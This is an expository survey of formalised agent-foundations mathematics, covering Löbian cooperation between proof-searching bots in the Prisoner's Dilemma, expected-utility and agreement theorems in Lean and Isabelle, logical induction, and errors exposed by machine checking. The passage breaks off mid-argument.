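In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A player always gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

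In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this version. For example, CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 0.

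Cooperation between identical copies is fragile, because renaming one variable in one copy makes both defect. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

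A version of FairBot with a limit on proof length cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of this version would do. About 95 per cent expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

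### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\vdash\varphi$ when a formal system proves the statement $\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical statement that a proof of $\varphi$ exists. For any system that includes Peano arithmetic,

$$\text{if}\quad \vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\quad\text{then}\quad \vdash\varphi.$$

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, then it can prove $\varphi$ itself.

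Löb's theorem means that the system proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, "if $\varphi$ has a proof, it is true", only for statements $\varphi$ it can already prove. This is surprising because we might expect a reliable system to accept this about every statement. Suppose $\varphi$ is "0 = 1". If the system could prove that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, it could also prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

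The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that means "if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Arithmetic can express such self-referring sentences because numbers can encode sentences and proofs.

1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it also proves that $\Psi$ has a proof. Combining this with $\Psi$ gives a proof of $\varphi$.
2. By assumption, a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, $\varphi$ is true.
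3. The conclusion of step 2 is exactly what $\Psi$ says, so the system has now proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, step 1 gives a proof of $\varphi$.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let $\varphi$ be "both programs cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and $\varphi$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument does not require identical code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

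### Modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only after proving both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

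Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists would also prove Peano arithmetic consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot therefore does this part of its search in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom.

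FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour have proofs, and the statements may concern how the opponent treats the agent itself or simpler modal agents. Against an opponent $X$, for example, FairBot's rule is

$$[\text{FairBot cooperates with }X]\ \leftrightarrow\ \Box\,[X\text{ cooperates with FairBot}].$$

Provability logic describes how $\Box$ behaves. In this logic, the rules of any two modal agents have exactly one joint solution, up to logical equivalence, and an algorithm can find it. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it reacts to the opponent's exact code, not just the opponent's behaviour.

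No modal agent does best against every opponent. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then some other modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality used a similar construction.

Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results by calculation, but such a program takes the underlying logic for granted. A. M. Berns has since formalised modal agents in Lean as ModalAgents, part of the 2026 library Formalized Agent Foundations. Duclaux and colleagues describe ModalAgents as the closest earlier work to their own, but it places no limit on proof length and does not model program execution.

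### Agents with a proof budget

FairBot as defined above searches through infinitely many proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", stops at a fixed length:

```
DupocBot(k), facing an opponent:
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols
       that the opponent plays C against DupocBot(k):
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

DupocBot cooperates with itself only if the proof that it does so fits within $k$ symbols. Critch (2016) proved the required version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Here $\Box_k\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols", and $\varphi[k]$ is a statement that mentions $k$. If the system proves, for all $k$ above some number, that $\Box_k\varphi[k]$ implies $\varphi[k]$, then for every sufficiently large $k$, $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols.

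The proof fits within the budget $k$ because one general argument covers all large budgets, and applying it to a particular $k$ requires little more than writing $k$ down. A budget of a billion, for example, takes 30 binary digits. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of $k$, so it is less than $k$ once $k$ is large enough.

If $\varphi[k]$ is "DupocBot($k$) cooperates with itself", the theorem shows that two copies cooperate. Two copies also form a program equilibrium. DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no opponent can get a payoff above 2.

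CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. Two copies with a large search budget defect against each other, even though the rule looks friendlier. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem yields such a proof. The default action does not decide the outcome in either case, because the search succeeds in both.

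Two Lean projects cover agents with proof budgets. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, formalises nine programs and the outcomes of their 45 pairings, including each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs, and an AI system that turns descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. The other project, by Duclaux and colleagues, also fixes every detail of the proof system that the agents search. Each paper presents its work as a first, and the two claims partly overlap. (For agents that cannot read each other's code, Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, formalises a wrapper that makes their commitments binding.)

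### A concrete proof system

Critch and colleagues proved their theorems for any extension of Peano arithmetic that meets certain efficiency requirements. Duclaux and colleagues instead define one system, $S$. It consists of Peano arithmetic, two constants $c_C$ and $c_D$ for the two actions, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

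One efficiency requirement was that the system can confirm a proof of length $\ell$ with another proof of length at most proportional to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker, degree-16 polynomial bound for $S$ and showed that it is enough for Löb's theorem. This result took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

The weaker bound suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most a power of $\log k$. The argument may still require enormous budgets. Even if that length were only $\log_2 k$, its sixteenth power would exceed $k$ for every budget from 4 symbols up to $10^{32}$. DupocBot may well cooperate with itself at much smaller budgets, but the Lean theorem states only that some threshold exists.

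The Lean proofs establish what the programs do without running them. A search through all strings in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try the right proof first, and conjecture that two DupocBots with a good search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they meet with the same large budget, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for $S$, at every budget, with an argument they call *transposition*:

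1. Take any proof in $S$ and swap $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout. The result is still a valid proof, because the rules of logic treat the two constants alike and the axioms of arithmetic mention neither. The axiom about actions becomes a copy of itself with its two halves exchanged, and $S$ includes that copy as an axiom too. The new proof has exactly as many symbols as the old one.
2. Swap C and D throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
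3. If a program finds a proof within its budget, its swapped version finds the swapped proof within the same budget, and the reverse is also true. Swapping both programs in a match therefore swaps both of their actions.
4. Swapping both programs in the match between DupocBot and CupodBot gives the same match with the players in the opposite order. So if DupocBot cooperates, CupodBot must defect, and if DupocBot defects, CupodBot must cooperate.
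5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The only remaining possibility is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs above, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Neither bot finds a proof of the other's move, because every such proof is longer than $k$ symbols.

Step 3 depends on how a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program. Duclaux and colleagues gave DupocBot and CupodBot names built from the same number and the two constants $c_C$ and $c_D$. The constants determine which program a name refers to, so swapping them turns one program's name into the other's. Ordinary code numbers would not work as names because the swap doesn't change them, so a sentence about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot.

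Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry, but objected that DupocBot and CupodBot are not perfect mirror images because the proof checker they both use does not have C and D swapped inside it. Duclaux and colleagues meet this objection by designing a proof system that treats the two actions identically. Their theorem does not cover a system with the more natural axiom that C is 0 and D is 1. In that system, a proof that a program returns 1 might be a few symbols longer than the mirror-image proof that another returns 0, and at some budgets only one of the searches would succeed.

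### A published answer that was wrong

Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent". It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The printed answer to an exercise marked as easy is that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate when they meet, which seems right because CooperateBot never defects.

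Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In formal logic, this statement means only "either I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement with a few more symbols, whatever the opponent does. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

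The printed answer fits the everyday meaning of "if". In that sense the statement is false, because CooperateBot would cooperate whatever DIMCID did. Critch and colleagues used Löb's theorem to prove that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot, and those theorems still hold. The correction also settles their open problem of what happens when DIMCID plays DupocBot. Since DIMCID always defects, DupocBot can never prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect.

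The table shows the outcomes for large, equal budgets. The first letter in each cell is the action of the program named on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | CC | DD | CC | DC | DD |
| CupodBot | CC | DD | CD | DD | DD |
| DIMCID | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |

### Outcomes that depend on the length of proofs

Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs and proved the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

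One of the nine is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with every program except CupodBot, including DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. That proof must show that a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols finds nothing.

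Some searches fail even though no proof of at most $k$ symbols shows that they fail. AntiBot, another program in the paper, searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Finding one would mean that $S$ had proved something false, so AntiBot defects. But no proof that short shows that it defects, because AntiBot would find the proof and cooperate.

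For CupodTrollBot, the question reduces to one about the consistency of $S$. A contradiction in $S$ would let it prove every statement, including the one CupodTrollBot tries to prove. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended, in a few lines, to a proof that $S$ has no proof of a contradiction with up to about $k$ symbols. $S$ can prove this for any given $k$ by checking every possible proof up to that length, but doing so takes far more than $k$ symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof needs at least $k^\varepsilon$ symbols for some $\varepsilon>0$. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result showing whether about $k$ symbols are enough.

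The Lean theorem for this match covers both possible results of DupocBot's search. If the search succeeds, both programs cooperate, and if it fails, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. The library contains no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. With an added axiom about proof lengths, all 78 outcomes could have been declared settled.

The same problem affects PrudentBot when it has one budget $k$ for both of its searches. Two copies cooperate if certain proofs fit within the budget and defect if they don't. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded agents "with the right parameters". A larger budget for the search about DefectBot might achieve this, as PA+1 does when proofs have no length limit.

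AI agents wrote most of the Lean code in about two months, while the authors designed the definitions and theorem statements. The project builds on Foundation, a Lean logic library. According to its Reservoir entry, Foundation's developers work on arithmetic, incompleteness and provability logic, among other areas. A reader has to check Foundation, the theorem statements and ten definitions, including those of proof length and of what a program plays.

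### Agents that rewrite themselves

A program can also reason about its own code and change it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, designed in 2003, rewrites any part of itself, including its proof searcher, when it proves that the change is beneficial. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks which problems agents of this general kind could ever solve, and has formalised part of the answer in Lean.

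Suppose an agent can consult some source of answers $A$, such as a database, and a program with access to $A$ could carry out every change the agent makes to itself. Lu's central theorem states that if the whole process solves a yes-or-no problem for every input, then a single fixed program with access to $A$ could solve it too. The fixed program stores the agent's current code, including its method of improvement, as data and runs it step by step. So self-revision alone cannot let such an agent decide which programs with access to $A$ eventually halt. The theorem still allows practical improvement, such as getting faster at problems the agent could already solve in principle.

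Lu also asks when an agent that learns from a teacher can safely stop asking questions. In one example, the teacher has chosen some of the last three binary positions, and the correct answer for a whole number is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher has chosen the last two. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the leftmost of the three digits gives the same answers, but the two rules give different answers for 1 (001).

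The agent learned nothing from asking about 6, because 6 in binary is 110, the sum of 011 and 101 without carrying, so the first two answers already determined the third. If the agent asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits all three answers, and it no longer needs the teacher. In general, a problem with $r$ independent features of this kind takes at most $r$ questions, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer. For a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, the agent needs at most $N-1$ questions if it has a set of test inputs that distinguishes every pair of rules that differ on some input.

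No program can produce such a set for arbitrary rules. Suppose one rule always answers 0, and another answers 1 for the number $t$ if a certain program halts within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If the program ever halts, the rules differ, and the test set must include a $t$ by which it has halted. Checking the finitely many values of $t$ in the set would therefore show whether the program halts, which would solve the halting problem.

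Lean has checked parts of each of these arguments. Lu lists the remaining obligations separately:

| Result | Checked in Lean | Listed as open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revision adds no solvable problems | The simulation argument, using a definition of computing with $A$ based on Mathlib's | A proof that this definition matches standard machines with access to $A$ |
| Learning with $r$ features | Which answers the questions determine, and the minimum number of questions | The complete learning procedure as a program |
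| Learning from $N$ candidate rules | A working learner, with proofs that it stops, is correct and asks at most $N-1$ questions | None listed |
| No program can produce the test set | The step from a test set to a test for whether some 1 ever appears | The application to the halting problem, and a construction of the set with a halting oracle |

The checked proofs use no `sorry` and no extra axioms. Lu describes the learning arguments as classical, so errors are more likely in the links between those arguments and the theory of computation. Several of these links are still open. For example, the negative result about test sets depends partly on a proof on paper. Lu's project includes a file that lists every formal statement in the paper with its unproved parts, and a strict build option that fails if any part is unproved.

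## Which theorems about rational preference and belief have been machine-checked?

Researchers have machine-checked proofs of two theorems about assumptions behind theories of universal agents. These theories assume that a rational agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences, while Aumann's agreement theorem shows what Bayesian revision implies for people who start with the same beliefs. Nobody appears to have formalised logical induction, which extends rational belief to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted.

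### From preferences to utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
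- **Continuity:** in that case, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.
- **Independence:** mixing $p$ and $q$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

For a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ represents them, so that

$$p\succsim q\iff\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x),$$

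where $p\succsim q$ means that $p$ is at least as good as $q$.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example of how to find an agent's utilities. The agent likes a holiday in Paris best, one in Rome second and one in a remote village least. Paris is assigned a utility of 1 and the village 0. The agent then chooses between Rome for certain and a lottery between Paris and the village. If it takes the lottery when the chance of Paris is 80 per cent, takes Rome when the chance is 60 per cent, and is indifferent at 70 per cent, the utility of Rome is 0.7.

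We can use this number to predict other choices. Suppose a new lottery gives Paris and Rome a 40 per cent chance each and the village 20 per cent. By independence, we can replace Rome in this lottery with the equivalent 70 per cent chance of Paris. The lottery then gives a 68 per cent chance of Paris, which is slightly worse than getting Rome for certain.

The utility scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any preference. Li's proof of this is sound, but one of the illustrations contains an arithmetic error. It multiplies by 4 and adds 1, and gives the new utilities as 5, 3.5 and 1, when the middle one should be 3.8. Lean didn't catch this because it doesn't check the arithmetic in a paper's prose.

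Independence is the most disputed axiom. In Maurice Allais's paradox, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates the axiom.

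### The Isabelle and Lean versions

Parsert and Kaliszyk published the earlier formalisation in 2018, in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*. They represent lotteries with the probability mass functions in Isabelle's library, restricted to a finite set of outcomes. They mix two lotteries by tossing a biased coin to decide which one to draw from.

Their proof follows the holiday example. A finite set of outcomes has a best and a worst, and they first show that no lottery is better than the best or worse than the worst. By continuity, every lottery is then as good as some mixture of these two. The chance of the best outcome in that mixture is unique, because a higher chance would make the mixture strictly better. This chance is also linear, so mixing two lotteries averages their chances, and the formula for expected utility follows from this. The development takes almost 2,400 lines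 and introduces each assumption only where a proof needs it, whereas most books assume all of them from the start.

Li's Lean version represents a lottery as a real-valued function on a finite type, with proofs that its values are nonnegative and sum to one. It splits independence into a rule for strict preference and a rule for indifference, and proves that the two together are equivalent to the usual axiom.

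Li also changes the continuity axiom, and the new version is too strong. It covers any three lotteries where $p$ is at least as good as $q$, $q$ is at least as good as $r$, and $p$ is strictly better than $r$. It requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be strictly better than $q$, and another to be strictly worse, with both weights strictly between 0 and 1. But $q$ can be the same lottery as $p$. If both are Paris and $r$ is the village, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than Paris. Li proves in a separate claim that, by independence, every such gamble is strictly worse.

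The axioms therefore contradict each other unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, in which case a constant utility function represents its preferences. The Lean theorem is valid, but it does not apply to the traveller in Li's example. The fault appears in both the mathematical notation and the printed Lean code. To repair it, one can require $p$ to be strictly better than $q$ and $q$ strictly better than $r$, and treat ties separately.

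The command `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem, because the conditions on preferences are hypotheses of the theorem rather than Lean axioms. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans Representation Layer* (2026) checks related theorems about utility. It reports only Lean's three standard axioms but notes that its theorem statements contain further assumptions.

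Parsert and Kaliszyk also prove the converse, that every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies their axioms, so their axioms must allow an agent to prefer some options to others. Attempting the same proof with Li's axioms would have revealed the fault, because it would fail for any agent that isn't indifferent to everything.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Neither formalisation covers infinitely many outcomes. Parsert and Kaliszyk note that the theorem extends to infinite sets, but they did not formalise the extension.

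Their proof needs a best and a worst outcome, and an infinite set may have neither. If the prizes are €1, €2, €3 and so on, there is no best one. This problem can be solved when each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, by finding utilities for larger and larger finite sets of prizes and rescaling those utilities to agree.

An agent that satisfies the axioms for all lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes must have bounded utilities. Suppose instead that utility equals money, and a lottery pays €2 with probability ½, €4 with probability ¼, €8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each prize adds €1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Any chance of playing, however small, is then better than €10 for certain, so no mixture of this lottery with €0 is exactly as good as €10, and continuity fails. The expected-utility formula also needs a further axiom for lotteries with infinitely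 many prizes, because linearity covers only mixtures of finitely many lotteries.

*Game Theory in Lean4*, a library of machine-checked game theory, allows lotteries with countably many outcomes. A lottery with infinite expected gains has the value $+\infty$, unless its expected losses are also infinite. In that case it has no expected value and fails any comparison that a proof of equilibrium requires. These rules take the payoffs as given and do not derive them from preferences.

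An agent with a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts has finitely many possible histories, so the Isabelle theorem applies. An infinite lifetime allows uncountably many histories, and a random environment may give each one probability zero, so listing the probability of each history no longer specifies a lottery. Even in the finite case, the theorem assigns a utility to each whole history, and that utility need not be a sum of rewards like the one AIXI maximises.

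### Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Suppose someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is card 4. They consider the event $E$ that the card is 1 or 4.

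| Card | Cards Ann considers possible | Ann's probability of $E$ | Cards Ben considers possible | Ben's probability of $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

If the card is 1, each knows the other's probability. Ann knows that the card is not 4, so she knows that Ben's is ⅓. Ben knows that Ann's is ½ because it always is. They still disagree, which the theorem allows because Ben's probability is not common knowledge. Ben thinks the card might be 3. If it were, Ann would think it might be 4, in which case Ben's probability would be 1.

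The proof uses the smallest set $C$ of cards that contains the true card and, for each card in $C$, every card that Ann or Ben would consider possible if that card were the true one. Here $C$ contains all four cards, because Ben cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart and Ann cannot tell 3 from 4. A person's probability is common knowledge only if it is the same for every card in $C$.

Averaging Ann's probabilities over $C$, weighted by how likely each piece of information is, gives the probability of $E$ given $C$: ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. Averaging Ben's must give the same number: ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½. If Ann's probability were $a$ throughout $C$ and Ben's were $b$, the averages would be $a$ and $b$ themselves, so

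$$a=P(E\mid C)=b.$$

The same argument works for any number of people, the case that *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) takes up.

Ann and Ben can reach agreement by talking. If Ben announces ⅓, both know that the card is not 4. If the card were 3, Ann would now say 0, so if she still says ½, Ben can rule out 3 as well. He is left with cards 1 and 2 and also says ½. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) that two people need to exchange only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits to agree within $\varepsilon$ with high probability, however much each of them knows.

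### Accounting for Aumann's assumptions

In 2026 the startup Axiom Math and the Harvard economist Scott Kominers announced a Lean proof of the theorem. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* is the code for *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, a paper by Ruiz Chen and colleagues. It contains the input and output of the company's AI prover, and a version of the proof that people tidied by hand. It also covers common *p-belief*, where people need only assign probability at least $p$ to each claim that common knowledge would make certain. In the usual theorem of this kind, their probabilities for the event can differ only by an amount that vanishes as $p$ approaches 1.

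The paper's subtitle promises "assumption accounting". For the averaging proof above, the account is as follows.

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The two probabilities are common knowledge | Makes each constant throughout $C$ | Needed, as the card example shows |
| The two people have the same prior | Gives both the same probability of $E$ given $C$ | Replaceable by that one equality |
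| Each person's information divides the possibilities into separate cells | Lets the averages add up without double counting | Replaceable, with a different proof |
| There are finitely or countably many cells | Makes the sum possible | Needed for this proof |
| Every set of possibilities that the two could identify by pooling their information has positive probability | None, if $C$ has positive probability | Idle |

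Aumann imposed the last condition. If card 3 had probability zero, Ann and Ben's information would violate it, but the averaging argument would still work. In Lean, one can even drop the requirement on $C$, because Lean defines 0/0 as 0. If posteriors are defined by division and $C$ has probability zero, both people's posteriors are 0 and the theorem holds trivially. Brandenburger (2026) instead defines a separate probability measure for each conditioning event, and proves an agreement theorem without a common prior, partitions or positive probabilities.

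Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, asked what anyone had learned from the Lean proof, since economists had known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A commenter, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the formalisation had reduced this assumption to the single equality in the table. He is correct, but the equality is hardly weaker than the conclusion. Once Ann's and Ben's probabilities are common knowledge, each equals that person's probability of $E$ given $C$, so assuming that these conditional probabilities are equal amounts to assuming that Ann and Ben agree. The reduction shows exactly where the common prior enters the proof, but it gives little help in finding new cases where people must agree.

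Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reported that machine-checking had found an assumption Aumann stated but never proved. "Broken" is too strong, because the averaging argument is complete for finitely many possibilities and the theorem now has a Lean proof.

Other assumptions are part of the model, so they are harder to find by inspecting a formal theorem's hypotheses. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists several that Aumann's proof uses but his statement omits. These include the assumptions that people commonly know which prior they share, that they commonly know that everyone updates by conditioning on evidence, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. All three are built into the table of cards, which gives Ann and Ben one prior, one rule for updating and fixed cells of information.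 A Lean version with the same structure would not list them as separate hypotheses.

### Belief about unproved mathematics

Bayesian reasoning requires certainty about logic. A provable statement is true in every possible case, so its probability must be 1, even if nobody has found the proof. A person would sensibly give a 10 per cent probability that a remote digit of π is 7, but an ideal Bayesian has to give 0 or 1.

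*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard for reasoners that have not worked out every logical consequence of what they know. It treats the probability of each statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Prices may change daily as a separate process proves more theorems.

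A *trader* is a polynomial-time program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. Its holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

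Suppose a program quickly writes out a sequence of true statements, one per day, whose proofs take years to find. If infinitely many of them cost less than $0.90 on the day they appear, a trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It never risks more than $0.90 at a time and gains at least $0.10 on each share, so its profits grow without limit. In a logical inductor, new statements of this kind must therefore eventually cost about $0.90 or more when they appear, long before anyone proves them. The same argument works for any price below $1. But the criterion sets no deadline, because a trader can make only a finite profit from any finite period of bad prices.

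The main theorem of *Logical Induction* (2016) is that a computable logical inductor exists. The construction resembles a Bayesian mixture. It lists all the traders, gives each a limited budget that shrinks further down the list, and combines them into one. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot profit. A program can find close enough rational-number prices by searching.

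A natural first target would be to prove that, for any countable list of traders, there is a market that none of them can exploit. This needs Brouwer's theorem and careful accounting of budgets, but no theory of computation. *Game Theory in Lean4* already relies on a checked library of fixed-point theorems. Proving that the market is computable is harder, because it requires writing the whole construction as a program in a formal model and proving that each day's search ends. The full criterion also requires a program that lists every polynomial-time trader. The complexity package of *Game Theory in Lean4* includes polynomial-time machines, which could be a starting point.

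The self-trust results would probably be the hardest to formalise. They concern the prices a logical inductor gives to statements about its own future prices, so a formal proof has to express the market's program in arithmetic. Ilin's archive contains this kind of encoding, as part of a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but someone would still have to connect it to the market.

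## What errors and hidden assumptions has checking exposed?

Formalising agent theory and the mathematics around it has exposed four kinds of fault: false lemmas behind true theorems, gaps in proofs, false printed claims, and unstated premises. Milovanov's Lean library has the most examples. It lists repairs and counterexamples alongside the theorems they concern, and keeps further counterexamples in a second library that the main one does not import.

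### A false lemma behind a true theorem

The clearest case is Milovanov's own 2024 journal paper on the predictor that uses the single best explanation. By November 2026, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* listed a formal counterexample to Lemma 5 of the 2024 paper.

The lemma concerns *randomness deficiency*, which measures how badly a hypothesis $P$ fits a string $x$ compared with the universal prior $M$. Apart from rounding, it is

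$$d(x\mid P)=\log_2\frac{M(x)}{P(x)}.$$

A run of 1,000 zeros has a deficiency of nearly 1,000 bits for a fair coin, because its probability is $2^{-1000}$ under the coin and far higher under $M$. According to Lemma 5, if a string has deficiency $D$, every longer string that begins with it has deficiency at least $D-2\log_2 D$, up to a constant. This would mean that a sequence that has looked very untypical can never look typical again.

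This is true of a fair coin, and of any other single hypothesis, but the constant depends on the hypothesis. The printed proof needs one constant for all computable hypotheses, and no such constant exists. Suppose $P$ tosses a fair coin for the first 1,000 bits and then produces a fixed, patternless 1,000-bit string $r$ with certainty. A run of 1,000 zeros again has a deficiency of nearly 1,000. Appending $r$ to the run leaves its probability under $P$ at $2^{-1000}$. Under $M$, the $2^{1000}$ possible continuations have a total probability of at most 1, so for some choice of $r$ the longer string has a probability of at most $2^{-1000}$. Its deficiency is then 0 or less, although the lemma guarantees about 980 minus a constant. Any fixed constant fails in the same way once the strings are long enough.

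The example works because the program for $P$ contains $r$. The printed proof constructs a semimeasure from $P$ and uses the fact that $M$ dominates it. The dominance factor is about $2^{-K(P)}$, which is tiny here, but the proof treats it as a constant. As in the invariance theorem, the phrase "up to a constant" leaves the order of quantifiers unclear.

The main theorems do not use the lemma, and Milovanov had proved them without it in 2020. That proof judges each hypothesis only on strings where it has the best score. If the true source is $P$ and the sequence has deficiency $D$, every winning hypothesis $Q$ satisfies

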